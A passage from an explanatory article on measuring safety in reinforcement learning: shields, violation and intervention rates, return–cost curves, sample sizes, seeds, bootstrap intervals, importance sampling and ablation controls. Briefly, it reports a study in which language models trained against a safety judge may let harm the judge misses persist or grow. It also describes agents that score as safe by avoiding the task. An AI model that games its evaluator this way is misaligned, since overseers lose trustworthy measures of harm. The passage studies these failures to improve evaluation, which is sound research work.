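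An agent like C can also have a safe return. On Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice with holes, the shielded policies trained on few recordings avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and they fell into holes. The shield made the policies safer, but neither method produced an agent that could cross the lake until it had more data.

### Harm during training

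The total cost of training is the sum of the costs at every training step:

training cost = Σ c_t

Ray and colleagues argue that this figure will matter more over time. They expect things like human behaviour to be hard to simulate, which would push developers to train agents in the real world, where a robot should never injure people while it explores.

The total number of violations depends on the length of training, so comparing totals is fair only if all agents train for the same number of steps. The total also doesn't show when the violations happened. An agent with 200 violations in the first tenth of training and none afterwards has the same total as one whose violations are spread evenly, but only the second is still committing violations at the end. A plot of the running total shows the difference, because the line goes flat when the violations stop.

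*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such plots for two tasks in an extension of MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds, with results averaged over five runs per setting. In the task with slippery tiles beside lava, PPO without a shield reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. With a shield that limited the risk of each action to 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned a high reward early and had only a few violations.

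The reward looked acceptable because it combined success and harm in one number. With 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into lava, an agent that reaches the goal in 90% of episodes and falls into lava in the other 10% averages 0.8. Someone who saw only the reward curve could think the agent was a little slow to learn.

In the other task, the agent must avoid a patrolling adversary. It loses 1 point if the adversary catches it and 0.01 for every step. The shield allowed no risk, and the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low while the number of catches rose steadily, so here the reward alone would have revealed the problem.

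These conditions favour the shield because the software generates the shield's model from the simulator, so the model contains the exact probability of slipping. The results show what a shield can do when its model is correct. They also show that a decent return is poor evidence of safety.

Tomilin and colleagues measure harm during training relative to the cost limit d. Their cumulative violation is the average overshoot, as a fraction of the limit:

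cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, J_C − d) / d

A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average, counting times within the limit as zero. In the benchmark, P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it had the highest cumulative violation on seven. On a task with a running humanoid robot, its cost exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average. Figures for the finished policies alone would leave out the violations that came with this faster learning.

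This measure excludes all harm below the limit. If the limit is 25, an agent with a cost of 24 in every episode scores a perfect 0. The formula also does not work for a limit of zero.

### How often the shield steps in

For a shield that replaces or projects actions,

intervention rate = steps at which the shield changed the action / all steps

This measure indicates how much the agent depends on its shield, not how much harm it causes. It is useful when several shields prevent every violation, because their harm figures are then the same.

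Krasowski and colleagues faced that situation in their benchmark, which compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and holding a small drone in position despite random disturbances. They combined each method with several learning algorithms, five in all, and trained each algorithm with ten random seeds. All three methods used the same set of safe states, calculated in advance, so any difference between them came from how they corrected actions, not from one shield having more cautious rules.

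Only the unshielded agents violated the safety condition, and they still did so after their training had converged. On the drone task, shielded agents with replacement needed far fewer corrections than those with projection and earned a higher reward on average. Krasowski and colleagues report that a lower intervention rate often went with a higher reward.

One likely reason is that projection keeps the drone at the edge of what is safe. It has few safe actions at the next step, so one correction tends to lead to another. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an action was corrected gave the lowest intervention rates and the highest rewards, above the average of the unshielded agents. The agents trained with this penalty had learned to choose safe actions more often by themselves.

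Masking leaves nothing to correct, so instead of the share of corrected steps, Krasowski and colleagues reported the average size of the safe action set during an episode divided by its size when the drone is in balance. As they write the formula, this ratio goes up when the agent has more freedom, while the share of corrected steps goes up when the shield interferes more, so the two figures can't be used to rank masking against replacement.

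Reweighting shields need another definition, because they change the probabilities of actions without correcting any particular action. A natural choice is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. At the street corner where the probabilistic logic shield cut the probability of "left" from 0.50 to 0.18, this is 0.32, which means that at least 32% of choices in that state would have to change to turn the original policy into the shielded one.

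A low intervention rate may mean that the policy has learned to be safe, that the shield is missing dangers, or that the agent is standing still, like C. A high rate can come from a reckless policy or an overcautious shield. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious shield could leave a vehicle at the side of the road forever.

Other measures help distinguish these cases. Heck and colleagues report the probability of harm and the share of actions each shield allows, so the less restrictive of two equally safe shields scores better. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports task success and how often the shield overrides the agent.

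### Putting safety and success together

Wagner and colleagues use two measures designed for tasks in which any violation is unacceptable:

safety probability = (1/N) Σ 1[C_i = 0]

safe reward = (1/N) Σ R_i · 1[C_i = 0]

where R_i is the return of episode i. The safety probability is 1 minus the violation rate, so it has the same blind spot: it treats a brief touch and a pile-up alike. The safe reward averages the returns after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero. If a delivery is worth 1, ignoring the discount, A scores 0.88, B 0.89 and C 0. This puts C last, as it should.

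Their algorithm, SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation), is designed to avoid agents like C, which strict methods tend to produce. If the cost limit is zero and the policy still causes harm, CPO uses each update to reduce cost as much as it can and ignores the reward. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed fraction β of the largest possible reduction, so it can use the same update to raise the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version with finitely many states, the cost still falls to the lowest achievable level.

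They tested it on seven tasks with five seeds per method, 20 million training steps and a cost limit of zero for all the baselines. These are some of the results for a robot that has to reach a series of goals among hazards:

| Method | Safety probability | Safe reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 0.88 | −2.2 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 0.86 | −1.3 | 9.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.47 | 1.3 | 42 |
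| FOCOPS | 0.34 | 2.2 | 88 |

C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, looks safest on both measures of harm, but this may be partly because it stays away from the goals as well as the hazards. Its reward is negative because the robot loses points for moving away from the goal. In videos of a car on a similar task, CPO and C-TRPO stayed out of the area containing the goals and hazards. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) raises a similar concern about simulated driving, where a lower cost may partly reflect cars that moved less.

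The table also shows a weakness of the safe reward: FOCOPS scores highest even though two-thirds of its episodes contain a violation, because it earns so much in the rest. Wagner and colleagues therefore count a safe reward as best only if the method's safety probability is at least 50%. That threshold is lenient for a safety claim, and SB-TRPO itself had violations in about a third of its episodes on this task.

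Safe reward can also rise when a failing agent commits violations, because replacing a negative return with zero raises the average. On one box-pushing task, Lagrangian PPO had a mean return of −0.47 but a safe reward of −0.29.

SB-TRPO offers a better balance than most of the baselines in these tests, but the setup gave it a slight advantage. Wagner and colleagues chose β = 0.75 for SB-TRPO after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, but left the baselines at their default settings apart from the cost limit.

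*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a simpler joint measure, the safe goal count, which is the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without breaking any constraint. If we counted test episodes instead, A would score 880, B 890 and C 0. But the count treats harmful and harmless failures alike. Two agents that each succeed safely in 900 of 1,000 episodes get the same score, even if one injures someone in each of the remaining 100 and the other only fails to deliver its parcel.

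#### Why one score is not enough

Researchers could also subtract harm from success and rank agents by the result. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, warn that a single score can hide the trade-off between the two. They tested eight algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations. For each problem they first picked out the Pareto-efficient algorithms, meaning those that no other algorithm beat on both reward and violations. They then scored these algorithms with

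S_α = α · R̃ − (1 − α) · C̃

where R̃ and C̃ are the reward and the violations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is the weight on reward. Instead of choosing one weight, they tried 101 values from 0 to 1 and recorded which algorithm led over the widest range.

Lagrangian TRPO did best. It was Pareto-efficient on seven of eight problems, but it met the cost limit of 25 on only five. Pareto efficiency is a weak test of safety. C would pass it too, because its cost is zero and no agent can have a lower one.

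When agents are ranked by a single score, the order of two agents can depend on which others are in the comparison. Take the three delivery agents, with α = 0.4 and mean cost as the measure of violations. A scores 0.16, C scores 0 and B scores −0.2, so A wins. If B is removed, A has the highest cost, and rescaling raises its C̃ from 0.4 to 1. A's score falls to −0.2 and C wins, although neither agent has changed. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw, that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and favour algorithms with high rewards.

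#### Curves of return against cost

The best way to report both return and cost is a curve. Researchers train each agent at several levels of caution, by varying the cost limit, the penalty or the shield's risk threshold, and plot each level's return against its cost. Spoor and colleagues drew such a curve for Lagrangian agents. The safety gain is then the difference in cost between the two agents' curves at the same return. A shield without an adjustable threshold gives only one point, but researchers can still compare it with the baseline's curve.

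Wagner and colleagues' own tests illustrate what goes wrong without a curve. They built two versions of SB-TRPO that estimate the advantage of an action differently. One uses only the recorded returns, and the other also uses a learned network. On the task with a series of goals, the results were:

| Version | β | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded returns only | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
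| With learned network | 0.75 | 0.51 | 5.0 |
| With learned network | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.7 |

Slightly increasing β only for the version with the network gives it almost the same safety and reward as the version without it. At the same β, the version without the network looks 17 percentage points safer because the comparison uses different points on what may be nearly the same trade-off curve between safety and reward.

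*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, grouping results by return and comparing agents only within each group. The task is to balance a pole on a cart, and an episode counts as unsafe if the pole tilts more than 9 degrees at any point. Near the top return of about 500, the paper's own method had the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost all comparisons. Grouping by return would also keep C from winning, because C would share no group with an agent that delivers parcels.

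A curve misses whatever its safety measure misses. With mean cost on one axis, A would look better than B, but with violation rate it would look worse. A study therefore needs to report both measures, either in two curves or in a curve and a table. Each point is also an estimate with its own margin of error, so two curves that lie close together may not differ at all.

### When the shield's rules also count the violations

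Any of these measures becomes circular if the rules that guide the agent also define what counts as unsafe. Ascari and colleagues, for example, count violations of the same kind of rules that their shield enforces. This makes little difference in their simulated town, where the rules are correct and the sensors are perfect, but where either is flawed, the measure can miss real harm.

Suppose the delivery agent's rules cover pedestrians but not dogs, and the shield steers the agent off the busy streets and through a park. Over 1,000 episodes, with at most one accident in each, the results might be:

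| | Pedestrians hit | Dogs hit | Violations by the rules | All accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Guided agent | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Counted by the rules, the guided agent has removed all harm, a safety gain of 2 percentage points. Counted by accidents, the gain is zero. (Whether hitting a dog is as bad as hitting a person is a fair question, but the rules answer it by ignoring dogs altogether.)

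The same problem arises when the shield and the violation counter share a sensor, even if the rules are complete. If the camera misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the shield allows the move and the counter records no violation.

The remedy is a measure of harm that is not used to guide, train or tune the agent. In a simulator, this can be the program's own record of every contact between objects, regardless of what the agent's sensors reported. On a real street, it could come from a bumper sensor or from people who review video of the trips. Someone who has not seen the rules should list the harms to count.

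*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) applies this principle to language models that learn from the scores of an automated safety judge. If the same judge also measured the results, the measurements would miss any harm it failed to recognise. Two separate language models therefore assess the responses, and their scores are never used in the reward. One of them checks all 76,800 responses in each training run.

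Researchers can then track the harm that the training judge misses, both as an amount and as a share of all remaining harm. If the share rises while the amount falls, the paper calls it concentration, which means training reduces the harm the judge detects faster than the harm it misses. If the amount rises, the paper calls it escape.

The same test works for a shield. The standard agent hit 10 dogs in 1,000 episodes. If the guided agent had hit 8 dogs and no pedestrians, the rules would cover none of its remaining harm, but it would still be safer than the standard agent in every respect. It instead hit 30 dogs, which shows that harm has shifted to something the rules don't cover.

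Because independent judges can be wrong too, *Jev-as-a-Reward* repeats its comparison under four definitions of harm: what the first judge flags, what the second flags, what both flag, and what either flags. For the delivery agent, a bumper sensor would miss a cyclist who swerved and fell without contact, and a person watching the video might miss a light knock. Counting everything that either one detects gives a more cautious figure but includes some false alarms.

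## How many runs and episodes does a safety claim need?

In tests of 1,000 episodes each, delivery agent A had 20 episodes with violations (2%) and agent B had 10 (1%). If the two agents were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 7% of such tests. Ruling out chance takes more episodes when the harm is rarer.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent has no violations in n independent episodes. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

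(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% after 500 clean episodes, or 60 bad episodes in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean episodes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

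The rule gives a pessimistic limit, not a best guess, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using it to compare options can lead to incoherent results. For example, an agent with no violations in 500 episodes gets a limit of 0.6%, while an agent with one violation in 500 has a measured rate of 0.2%, so comparing the two numbers makes the agent with the worse record look safer.

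Both agents need the same kind of interval. The Wald interval, the usual textbook formula, fails here because it has zero width when there are no violations. The Wilson interval avoids this, and gives 0 to 0.8% for the agent with no violations and 0.04% to 1.1% for the other. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formulas in simulations of programs that operate phone apps. With three attempts per task, 95% Wald intervals contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while 95% Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

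### Telling 2% from 1%

To compare two agents with violation rates p₁ and p₂, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent episodes. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% level, which means that equally safe agents will appear to differ in 5% of tests. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 episodes per agent. For rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, it gives about 23,500.

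Stopping as soon as the difference looks convincing saves episodes but makes a false result more likely, because each extra look at the data is another chance for a difference to appear by luck. Sequential tests allow early stopping by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes one that compares robot policies in 10 to 50 trials while controlling the risk of a false result.

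### Why 500 episodes may be worth only 85

These calculations assume that the episodes are independent. But 50 episodes from one trained agent all use the same network, and if that network has learned to cut a corner where pedestrians wait, the mistake can appear in many of them. For a claim about the training method, the effective number of episodes is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of episodes, m is the number per seed, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two episodes from the same seed. With ten seeds of 50 episodes and ρ = 0.1, the result is 500 / 5.9, or about 85.

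Even a correlation of 0.1 can mean large differences between agents. Suppose one trained agent in six commits violations in 12% of its episodes and the other five commit none. The average rate is 2% and ρ is about 0.1. A study that trains ten agents has a 16% chance of getting no dangerous ones. It would then almost certainly report 500 clean episodes, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.6%, less than a third of the true rate.

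Extra episodes per agent help very little, while extra seeds help a lot:

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Effective episodes, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 85 |
| 10 | 128 | 1,280 | 93 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 263 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 357 |

Ten seeds can never give more information than 10/ρ independent episodes, which is 100 here. Telling 2% from 1% would therefore take at least 230 seeds per method, however many episodes each seed is tested on. That is feasible on a small grid, where training 230 Lagrangian agents for 500,000 steps each would take about a day and a half at the speed Ascari and colleagues report for their laptop. It is not feasible with a slow simulator or a real robot.

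ρ depends on the task and the method, so researchers have to estimate it from how much more the violation rates vary between seeds than chance would explain. If ρ were 0.01, the original 500 episodes would give about as much information as 336 independent ones.

A safety claim about a single trained network avoids the problem. If a company trains one network, freezes it and puts it on the street, the public needs to know how safe that network is, not how safe the training method is on average. Each independent trip by the frozen network then counts as a separate observation. The result does not show how safe the company's next network will be, even if it is trained with the same code.

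### Resampling whole agents

A bootstrap turns this reasoning into an interval without requiring a formula for ρ. It treats the collected results as a stand-in for all possible results and draws from them repeatedly:

1. Draw ten seeds from the ten trained, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn seed, draw 50 of its episodes, also with replacement.
3. Calculate the violation rate of this artificial study.
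4. Repeat thousands of times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

Suppose two of the ten agents have six violations each in 50 episodes and the other eight have none, for an overall rate of 2.4%. Resampling the 500 episodes as if they were independent gives an interval of roughly 1% to 4%. Resampling agents as well as episodes gives roughly 0 to 6%, because some resamples include neither dangerous agent and others include the two a total of five times.

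D'Oro and colleagues measured how often intervals contain the true score when resampling skips a level of the data. Their data had attempts nested within app configurations, which were nested within tasks. Intervals from resampling only the attempts contained the true score 17% of the time, and resampling configurations too raised this to 56%. Only resampling at every level reached 95%. Their agents were already trained, so the levels did not include training seeds, but the same reasoning applies to seeds. Leaving out seeds can matter much less when they differ little. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which studies models trained on long observational records, leaving them out narrowed the intervals by about a fifth.

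*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the variance of an average over S seeds, K environments per seed and E episodes per environment:

σ²_seed / S + σ²_env / (SK) + σ²_episode / (SKE)

Only S appears in all three terms, so adding seeds is the only way to keep reducing the total.

The bootstrap also fails when all ten agents have clean records, because every artificial study is then clean too and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The reasoning behind the rule of three still works if seeds replace episodes. If none of the ten agents is dangerous, up to 26% of all agents trained this way could still be dangerous. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) calculates that even when all 50 seeds succeed at a task, the probability that a new seed will succeed could still be as low as 92.9%.

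### Same scenarios, many comparisons

Testing both agents on the same scenarios removes some of the luck, because neither can get easier streets than the other. Researchers then analyse the difference between the agents within each scenario. If the only possible results are "violation" and "no violation", only the scenarios where the agents' results differ help show which agent is better.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) tested two controllers for simulated robot arms on the same 1,000 episodes. The original failed in 144 and the improved one in 133. Treated as separate samples, these counts give a p-value of about 0.48, so the difference could easily be luck. But the improved controller succeeded in 19 episodes where the original failed, and failed in only 8 where the original succeeded. An exact McNemar test,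 which calculates how often 27 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly, gives p = 0.052. This paired comparison gives much stronger evidence of a difference between these two trained controllers, but it doesn't show whether the difference would persist if they were trained again.

For delivery agents with rates of 2% and 1%, pairing could at best reduce the requirement from 2,300 episodes per agent to about 780 shared scenarios. This assumes that the other agent fails in every scenario where the safer agent fails. Pairing does not increase the number of seeds, however, and having too few can make a significant result impossible. With five paired seeds, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test for paired differences, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, even if the guided agent is safer in all five pairs.

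Safety studies also tend to make many comparisons, across several baselines, tasks and measures of harm. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with six, each needs p below 0.0083. Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate then takes about 3,600 episodes per agent instead of 2,300.

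Holm's method gives the same protection but loses less power. With six comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/6, the next against 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *GraSP* (2026) uses it for six comparisons between language-model agents, two of which were close to the threshold. When a study tests many related hypotheses, Bista suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. This is more lenient. A study whose main claim is "safer" should name one primary comparison in advance.

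### How many seeds researchers use

Bista cites Henderson and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) when describing the documented history of conclusions that rested on few seeds, weak baselines and selected learning curves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues objected that most published comparisons reported only average or median scores and ignored the uncertainty from a limited number of training runs. On a set of Atari games, a fuller analysis led to substantially different conclusions from those based on averages alone.

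They recommended intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *CIG* (2026), a study of how agents explore, uses five seeds with this mean and bootstrap intervals, and calls the approach "community accepted". The interquartile mean is sensible for task scores because one extreme run cannot dominate the result, but in a safety study it can remove the runs that matter. If eight of ten agents have no violations and two have violations in 12% of episodes, the interquartile mean is zero. A safety study should report the ordinary mean and each seed's violation rate.

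Papers now commonly report intervals, but they still use few seeds. Among the shielding experiments, Yang and colleagues used five seeds and Ascari and colleagues used ten. Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of seeds affects the width of the interval by training eight algorithms with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval extended above and below the mean by about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They chose ten seeds and 128 test episodes for their main results.

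On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable. The measurements cover reward and mean cost, which vary from episode to episode. Estimating the rate of rare collisions would usually take more data.

### Finding rare failures sooner

Random testing wastes most of its episodes when failures are rare. One controller from He and colleagues, for a simulated four-legged robot, failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. At that rate, observing one failure takes about 2,800 episodes on average, and observing 100 takes about 280,000.

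An adversarial search looks for failures directly. It might shift a simulated pedestrian's starting point and speed, keep the changes that bring the agent closer to a collision, and repeat. One collision refutes a claim that the agent never hits anyone. But 50 collisions in 1,000 searched scenarios don't imply a 5% collision rate, because the search chose those scenarios for being dangerous. Finding no collisions doesn't establish safety either. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. In a comparison, each agent needs its own search with the same budget, since scenarios designed to make the standard agent fail may not expose the guided agent's weaknesses.

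Importance sampling also tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in normal use, but weights each failure to correct for this. If scenario s occurs with probability P(s) in normal use and q(s) in the test, a failure in s has weight P(s)/q(s).

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in 1% of trips, and the delivery agent hits the child in 10% of those and never hits anyone otherwise. The true collision rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary test trips would contain about one collision. If the child instead appears in half of the 1,000 test trips, about 50 will end in a collision, each with weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%, about as precise as an estimate from 53,000 ordinary trips.

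The estimate can still go wrong in several ways:

- **Missed failures.** If the agent also hits cyclists at night and the test never includes them, the estimate leaves those collisions out. In a test problem with three separate failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that methods which adapt their sampling as they go can overlook the third and give a biased failure rate.
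- **Rare, heavy weights.** If cyclists appear in the test but far less often than on the street, most tests will miss those collisions and report too low a rate. Occasionally a test will catch one, count it many times over and report too high a rate.
- **Wrong frequencies.** If children actually run out in 2% of trips, not 1%, the true collision rate is twice the estimate.

Choosing q well is hard because the ideal choice depends on the failure rate that the test is supposed to find, as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) points out. In work by He and colleagues, a network predicts which scenarios are risky. In 50 trials on a real robot arm, the weighted failure rate was 3.7% for their controller (95% interval 1.3% to 6.6%) and 8.5% for a comparison controller (4.6% to 13.1%). The weights were so uneven that, by a standard formula, the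 50 trials were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones. The same network also chose the training scenarios, so any danger it failed to recognise could be rare in both training and testing.

### What a proof can replace

If a proof shows that a shield prevents every violation in a model, researchers don't need to estimate the violation rate in that model or account for correlated episodes. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof, for example, applies to any policy the shield is attached to, so it covers agents trained with any seed, including those not yet trained.

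The proof can't show that real streets behave like the model, that the sensors work, or that the specification includes every harm that matters. It also doesn't measure how many parcels the agent delivers or how often the baseline causes harm, and researchers can't report a safety gain without the baseline's harm rate.

Testing the model's assumptions is subject to the same sample-size limit as counting collisions. If the proof excludes collisions whenever its assumptions hold, the collision rate can't exceed the rate at which those assumptions fail. Suppose researchers check 500 independent recorded trips and find no sensor errors and no pedestrian who moves in a way the model rules out. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 0.6% for both rates, the same as for 500 test episodes without a collision.

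A person can collect the recordings by pushing the sensors along the route on a cart before any agent learns to drive, and researchers can reuse them for every policy behind the shield. But pedestrians may behave differently around a cart pushed by a person than around a robot moving by itself, so the robot still has to make some of the trips.

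## Did the knowledge cause the gain?

Running enough seeds and episodes can show that a guided agent causes less harm than its baseline, but not that the rules are the reason. Adding a shield or a rule-based reward changes several things at once, and some of those changes could reduce harm regardless of what the rules are.

| Other explanation | How it could reduce harm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A more timid agent | It moves less, so it meets fewer hazards | Compare agents with equal task success |
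| Extra reward signal | Frequent feedback speeds up learning | Replace the rules with shuffled ones |
| More data or compute | The agent has had more practice | Give the baseline the same budget |
| An easier action space | The agent has fewer moves to learn about | Remove useless moves for both agents, and block random moves at the shield's rate |

### Testing the other explanations

Comparing agents at equal task success guards against crediting an agent for safety when it simply does less of the task, but finding no significant difference in success does not show that success is equal. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) adds a shield to a robot controller that works from camera images and written instructions. The shield cut the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task success went from 62.9% to 61.4%. The paper reports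 that this drop in success is not significant, but it does not claim equivalence because the data don't rule out a gap of more than 3 percentage points. Still, losing a few points in success would hardly explain a 38-point fall in collisions.

Rule-based rewards give an agent feedback at many steps, while the reward for completing a delivery comes only once. Suppose the delivery agent earns a small bonus at each step the rules rate as safe. A control agent would get the same number of bonuses of the same size, but at random steps. If the control agent's harm falls just as much, the content of the rules made no difference.

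*MetaShare* (2026), a study of language-model agents that read records of earlier failures, shows how closely control records can match the real ones. The control keeps the records' position, heading, number and format, but the descriptions no longer fit their outcomes.

The test also needs an agent with no rules, because shuffled rules can do harm. In an experiment in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), one agent sends a symbol to another, which then makes a decision. The receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50.0% with none, so the shuffled message was no worse than no message. A shuffled shield, however, could be worse than no shield if it blocked the only safe way out of a street. Comparing the true rules only with shuffled ones would then exaggerate the benefit of the true ones.

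Giving two methods equal data and compute is harder than it looks. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) tested an agent that learns a model of its environment, practises inside that model and uses it as a shield. On a grid task, they trained the comparison method, constrained policy optimization, for twice as many steps, which helps its final policy but inflates its total violations during training. On a fixed grid, the shielded agent had 1,262 violations during training, 92% fewer than the 16,455 under constrained policy optimization. The same agent without a shield is a better-matched baseline because it trained for the same number of steps. It had 2,306 violations, so the shielded agent's reduction was 45%.

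The last explanation in the table applies to any method that removes actions. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied Craftax, a game with 43 actions, many of which work only in particular places. "Descend", for example, works only on a staircase. An agent without a mask tries it elsewhere, gains nothing and makes it less probable. Because one network chooses the actions in every state, "descend" also becomes less probable on staircases the agent has not yet reached. For an idealised version of the network, they prove that

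π(descend | staircase) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the accumulated downward pressure from all the updates so far. With 43 actions, the probability starts at about 0.023 and falls below 0.0001 once K passes 5.5. In the experiments it fell that far within 50 million frames. One type of network needed 84% of its training to reach a return of 1 without a mask, but only 63% with one.

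A shield that happens to remove useless moves could make an agent learn faster, and a faster learner probably makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Masking useless moves, such as driving into walls, for both the shielded and unshielded agents removes this advantage.

Random blocking tests whether any restriction of the same size would have reduced harm. If the shield blocks a move at 8% of steps, the control blocks a randomly chosen move at 8% of steps. A stricter version also matches the timing, blocking a random move whenever the true shield would block one. With five moves to choose from, this version would still block the dangerous one a fifth of the time, so it retains some of the knowledge it is meant to remove.

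### Removing one component at a time

Guided agents often have several new parts, and an ablation can show which of them matters. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a system in which one program proposes several actions, a learned network ranks them by their predicted results, and a shield rejects unsafe ones. Its comparison set includes these versions, all with the same proposals and evaluation seeds:

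- the first proposal, with no check
- a simple collision check one step ahead
- the full shield without the ranking
- the ranking without the shield
- the shield and the ranking together
- a random choice among the proposals
- the choice that turns out best in hindsight, as an upper limit

The versions with only the shield or only the ranking are useful because the two components may prevent the same collisions. If they do, removing either one from the full system would not increase collisions. A researcher who tested only those removals might conclude that neither component mattered, even though each was sufficient by itself.

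An ablation also has to change only one thing. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, a filter on the robot's motor torques allowed more collisions than the paper's shield, which filters the robot's actions. The two filters also use different safety envelopes around the robot, so the paper does not conclude that filtering torques protects less.

### A driving study that tested its own explanation

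Tetteh and Fleming applied many of these checks to their own method in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026). The method's guidance comes from an image model rather than written rules, but the same checks would work for a shield.

The image model, CLIP, measures how well a picture matches a sentence. During training, it compared pictures of the road with descriptions of safe driving and of danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". Tetteh and Fleming added these scores to Lagrangian PPO in two places. The safe-driving score became a small bonus in the reward, scaled by a "gate" meant to shrink it when CLIP was unsure. They used the danger score when updating λ, the weight on cost, hoping it would warn of collisions, since the simulator records a cost only once a collision happens.

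They trained agents on three driving tasks. The harder tasks had both denser traffic and larger maps. There were three seeds per method on the easy task, five on the medium one and ten on the hard one, with 50 test episodes per seed. An episode counted as catastrophic if its cost exceeded 100, four times the cost limit. The last column comes from a second set of agents trained with CLIP in the same way, with five seeds per task:

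| Task | Lagrangian PPO | With CLIP | Change in points (95% interval) | With CLIP, repeat set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) | 25.2% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) | 21.2% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) | 27.6% |

On the hard task, CLIP reduced catastrophic episodes by more than a third, and nine of the ten seeds improved. On the easy task, it more than doubled them, and all three seeds got worse. Tetteh and Fleming found no cause for the increase. The two tasks differed in both traffic and map size, so the results cannot show which of them, if either, determines when CLIP helps.

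Tetteh and Fleming produced the repeat set while trying to test a recalibrated gate, but the recalibration was never active on these tasks, so they had trained the same method again. The two sets differed by 7 to 8 points on each task. With only the repeat set, the reduction on the hard task would have been 4 points instead of 12, CLIP would have appeared to help on the medium task, and the increase on the easy task would have remained. The original set's interval on the hard task excludes zero, so there is some evidence of a real reduction, but its size is uncertain.

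#### Was the car just more timid?

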